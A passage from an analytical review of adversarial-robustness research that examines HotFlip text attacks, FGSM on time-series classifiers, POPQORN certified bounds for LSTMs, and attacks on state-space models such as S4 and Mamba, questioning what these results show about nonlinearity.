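Anderson and colleagues also compared the LSTM with two linear models, a support vector machine and a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one weight per word. In one attack, they replaced the words in each review that most favoured the correct label with words that most favoured the wrong one. Five such swaps lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 59.36%, and both linear models did worse. The linear explanation predicts this result if the LSTM is less linear than the other two models.

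But Anderson and colleagues chose the words using the Naive Bayes classifier's own weights, so they compared a white-box attack on Naive Bayes with a transfer attack on the LSTM. The support vector machine also counts words, so it probably had similar weights. The strongest positive words included "gunga" and "din", and the strongest negative ones included "uwe" and "boll", evidently from the film *Gunga Din* and the director Uwe Boll. An LSTM that starts from pre-trained embeddings is less likely to treat such names as praise or criticism.

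### Why text strains a first-order estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose which character of a text to change. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b lowers one coordinate from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

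∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible replacement. To find the exact value for each replacement in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70, an attacker would have to run the network 13,800 times.

The gradient describes the effect of changing a slightly towards b, but an actual edit replaces a with b completely. The gradient's estimate of the score after the replacement is exact for a linear model, such as one that adds up a weight for each word, but in other models the gradient can rank the replacements wrongly.

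Suppose the score for the correct label is

s = tanh(2u) + 0.2v,

where u and v describe one word and both start at 1. The classifier is right as long as s is positive. One replacement would change u to −1, and another would change v to −1. The gradient predicts that the first will lower the score by 0.28 and the second by 0.40, so the attacker chooses the second. It does lower the score by 0.40, from 1.16 to 0.76, and the classifier is still right. The first replacement would have lowered the score by 1.93 and caused an error, but tanh is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient hid most of its effect. The nonlinearity makes this model harder to attack with a gradient, but one replacement is still enough to fool it.

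Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced this problem by recomputing the gradient after each change and keeping the ten most promising sequences of changes. They attacked a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Its convolutional layer builds a representation of each word from its characters, and a two-layer LSTM processes these representations.

The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required only 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. Keeping only the best candidate at each step worked less well, especially when success required high confidence. This is consistent with the gradient often misranking replacements, or with the replacements' effects depending on one another, but Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report how close the estimates were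 to the true changes.

For some articles, changing one character was enough to change the predicted class. Changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". Ebrahimi and colleagues found that such a change often moves a word's representation close to that of an unrelated word. After "local" became "loral", for example, its nearest neighbours were "moral" and "coral". The LSTM therefore received what looked like a different word, so the attack's success is weak evidence of how the LSTM responds to small changes in its input.

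Recomputing the gradient also mattered for defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on altered texts. To save time, they used a single gradient to make all the changes to each text at once. This training lowered the success rate of the full attack from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the full attack and the faster one used in training. Similarly, an image classifier trained against FGSM can remain vulnerable to iterative attacks.

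Replacing a whole word can easily change a sentence's meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier in *HotFlip*, they allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they didn't replace common function words. With one or two replacements, they could fool the classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues had no such rules, and their altered review, which begins with "Excellent", is arguably more positive than the original. They attacked an LSTM, while the word-level classifier in *HotFlip* was a convolutional network. Because both the rules and the architectures differed, we can't tell from these results whether LSTMs are easier to fool.

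### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, so an attacker can apply FGSM directly, changing each value slightly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) tested FGSM and an iterative attack, both with a budget of 0.1, on classifiers for 85 datasets. On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and the iterative attack by 56.89%.

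One gradient step therefore did about three quarters as much damage as the iterative attack. This is good evidence that the first gradient points in a harmful direction, while the shortfall suggests that the loss isn't exactly linear. The classifiers were convolutional networks with ReLU units, so these figures are only a baseline for comparison with an LSTM.

Networks trained on short series were harder to fool. The second most resistant dataset, ItalyPowerDemand, has only 24 values per series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer values to perturb, which fits the dot-product argument. But the datasets differ in more than length. Three of the six most resistant ones were simulated, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that small changes can't blur classes designed to be easy to tell apart. The half-black and half-white images resist attack for the same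 reason, even with 10,000 inputs.

*Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) describes traditional time-series classifiers as harder to attack than neural networks because their internal computations aren't differentiable. It also proposes attacks that can be used on both. As with gradient masking, being harder to attack doesn't mean that the traditional classifiers have fewer adversarial examples.

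### Certified bounds for LSTMs

An attack that finds an adversarial example gives an upper limit on the smallest harmful perturbation. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) computes a lower limit for recurrent classifiers, below which no attack can succeed. The method would find the true minimum for an exactly linear network, so any gap between its limit and that minimum comes from nonlinearity.

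The method encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones. Suppose that, for a given perturbation budget, the value entering a tanh unit can range only from l to u. One can then draw a straight line that stays above the curve over that range and another that stays below it. An LSTM also multiplies gates by other quantities, as in σ(v) · z, so Ko and colleagues enclose each product between two planes of the form

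αv + βz + γ.

They substitute these lines and planes into the network's equations, working backwards from the output to the input. This gives two linear functions of the input for each class, one always above the class's score and one always below it. Because these functions are linear, their largest and smallest values within the budget are easy to calculate. If the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class, no perturbation of that size can change the answer. A search over budgets then finds the largest one that passes this test.

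The planes fit well only when the ranges are small. If v and z both lie between −1 and 1, the best planes for σ(v) · z are at least 0.46 apart at the centre. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to 0.12. In a recurrent network, a loose bound at one step gives the memory a wider range at the next, which makes the next planes looser. The looseness can therefore grow with the number of steps even if each unit is only slightly nonlinear.

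Ko and colleagues tested this on MNIST, feeding each digit to the networks as a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 pieces. They compared LSTMs with plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. The figures below are average perturbations under the maximum norm for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Steps | Certified safe | Found by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
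| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The gap between the two limits widens with the number of steps by about the same factor in both kinds of network. If the multiplicative gates made LSTMs unusually nonlinear, one would expect the LSTM's gap to widen faster. The attack also needed perturbations of similar size for both, so the gates gave the LSTM little or no extra protection.

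Ko and colleagues also report an estimate called CLEVER, which comes without a guarantee. It divides the classifier's lead over a rival class by the steepest gradient found near the input. If the lead were exactly linear, this would be the size of the smallest perturbation that erases it. For the LSTMs, the attack needed a perturbation 3.3 times the estimate at 4 steps, 2.9 times at 7 and 2.6 times at 14. The discrepancy shrinks with more steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner's remark about "many rounds" of LSTMs suggests it should grow. The evidence is weak because 14 steps is far fewer than a speech recognizer takes, and because a better attack might have found smaller perturbations.

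In another experiment, Ko and colleagues perturbed one point at a time in handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. The certified limit was usually larger for later points. They attribute this to an early point affecting the position of everything drawn after it. The method itself could also produce this pattern, because a change to an early point passes through more steps and the bounds loosen at each one.

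### Models with a linear recurrence

State-space models offer a more direct way to vary the linearity of a recurrence. In the simplest kind, the memory x and the output y at step k are

x(k) = A · x(k−1) + B · u(k)

y(k) = C · x(k),

where u(k) is the input and training fixes the matrices A, B and C. The output is then a weighted sum of all inputs so far, and an input j steps back has the weight C · A^j · B. Models called S4, DSS and S5 work this way. Mamba computes B, C and the size of each time step from the current input, so the input controls what the memory keeps, as in an LSTM. All these models also have nonlinear layers, so even S4 is not linear as a whole.

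*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses SpaceTime, a state-space model for time-series forecasting. If its nonlinear layers pass their inputs through unchanged, the model reduces to one matrix H. The largest singular value of H is then the most that a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 can change the forecast, and the corresponding singular vector is the perturbation that causes this change.

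An attacker can therefore calculate the worst perturbation exactly, but the damage depends on A. In one experiment, the model read 84 hourly measurements. Over 84 steps, an exactly linear recurrence reduces a disturbance to 1.3% of its original size if the memory shrinks by 5% at each step, and increases it to 60 times its original size if the memory grows by 5%.

Anand and Pappas also tested linear forecasters on a noisy sine wave, and attacks did more damage when the input or forecast was longer. They attribute this to unstable matrices. But in the test with longer inputs, the eigenvalues of the matrix that processes the input were all below 1 in magnitude, so instability in that matrix can't have caused the increase.

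Anand and Pappas then designed an attack that uses no gradient. It multiplies all the readings by the same factor, chosen to keep the forecasting error just below the level that would trigger an alarm. They assume that the forecast will grow in proportion because the model is locally linear, but they don't measure this. On records of daily births in the United States, the attack produced an average error of 922.4, compared with 379.5 for a gradient attack. The gradient attack was a weak baseline, however, because it barely raised the error from the 379.1 measured without any attack.

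The result is also weak evidence about linearity. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output whenever its input doubles, even if it is highly nonlinear in other directions. A good forecasting model should also predict higher values when all the recent readings are higher, so the attack succeeds partly because the model responds correctly to its input.

### Five state-space models under the same attacks

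In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked five models that read images as a sequence of pixels: S4, DSS, S5, Mamba and Mega. Mega combines a fixed linear recurrence with attention. All five had the same width and number of layers.

Qi and colleagues used a ten-step gradient attack and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. They trained the models with several methods, including ordinary training and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images. The table gives accuracy under the ten-step attack and then under AutoAttack, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

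| Model | Recurrence | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, TRADES | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Fixed | 4.6%, 0.1% | 99.1%, 89.0% | 36.0%, 30.6% |
| DSS | Fixed | 7.3%, 0.2% | 99.0%, 89.5% | 37.4%, 32.6% |
| S5 | Fixed | 3.7%, 0.3% | 98.2%, 81.2% | 31.3%, 26.6% |
| Mega | Fixed, with attention | 9.5%, 0.3% | 99.1%, 11.1% | 43.7%, 37.5% |
| Mamba | Depends on input | 25.5%, 0.1% | 98.9%, 53.0% | 34.8%, 29.9% |

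After ordinary training on MNIST, Mamba is much more robust than the other models to the ten-step attack, but AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all the models to almost zero. Qi and colleagues suggest that Mamba's flexible recurrence helps it cope with adversarial examples, though its advantage was only against the weaker attack.

The contrast is sharper after TRADES training on MNIST. All five models keep at least 98% accuracy under the ten-step attack. AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 10 to 17 points for the three models with a fixed recurrence and no attention, by 46 points for Mamba and by 88 for Mega. The models whose response depends more on the input are harder to attack with ten gradient steps but much less robust. This fits the view that nonlinearity can hide adversarial examples without removing them. On CIFAR-10, though, the two attacks differ by about 5 or 6 points for every model,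 so the pattern may be specific to MNIST.

Adversarial training with the ten-step attack failed on MNIST. S4 classified 99.9% of attacked digits correctly but only 53.3% of clean ones, and its accuracy fell to 0.3% under AutoAttack. The other models failed in a similar way. Qi and colleagues think the models overfitted to the attack used in training.

The same training worked better on CIFAR-10, where Mamba had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 33.1%, and Mega the lowest, at 25.8%. With TRADES and two faster forms of adversarial training, Mega was the most accurate of the five against both attacks. With the two faster forms, Mamba had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. Because the ranking changes with the training method, these results are poor evidence that one kind of recurrence is inherently more robust.

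Qi and colleagues found that after TRADES training on CIFAR-10, Mamba's state-space layers increased the difference between clean and attacked signals more than 40-fold, far more than in the other models. They also argue that errors can explode in Mamba because its formula for B contains an inverse that grows without limit as the time step shrinks. This argument fails because the formula multiplies the inverse by terms that shrink at least as fast. In one dimension, with A = −1 and a time step of 0.01, the inverse is −100, but the effective B is only about 0.01 times the original.

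None of these comparisons isolates the effect of recurrence. Qi and colleagues tested neither an LSTM nor a Transformer, and their five models differed in attention and other layers as well as in how they updated their memory. Anderson and colleagues changed both the model and its word representations, and Żelasko and colleagues' two speech recognizers differed in more than recurrence.

The nearest thing to a controlled change is a small module that Qi and colleagues added to S4 and DSS. It takes the output y of the linear recurrence and computes

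σ(L₁(y)) ⊙ y + σ(L₂(y)),

where L₁ and L₂ are linear maps learned in training and σ is a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh function. The first term multiplies the signal by a number that depends on the signal, much as an LSTM's output gate does, while the recurrence itself stays linear.

They trained both models on CIFAR-10 with each of the three functions and two kinds of adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.6 to 5.4 points in eleven of the twelve combinations and fell by 3.2 points in the other. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains, because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. But accuracy on clean images also rose, by 2 to 6 points, and the module adds parameters, so the gated models may just have been better classifiers overall.
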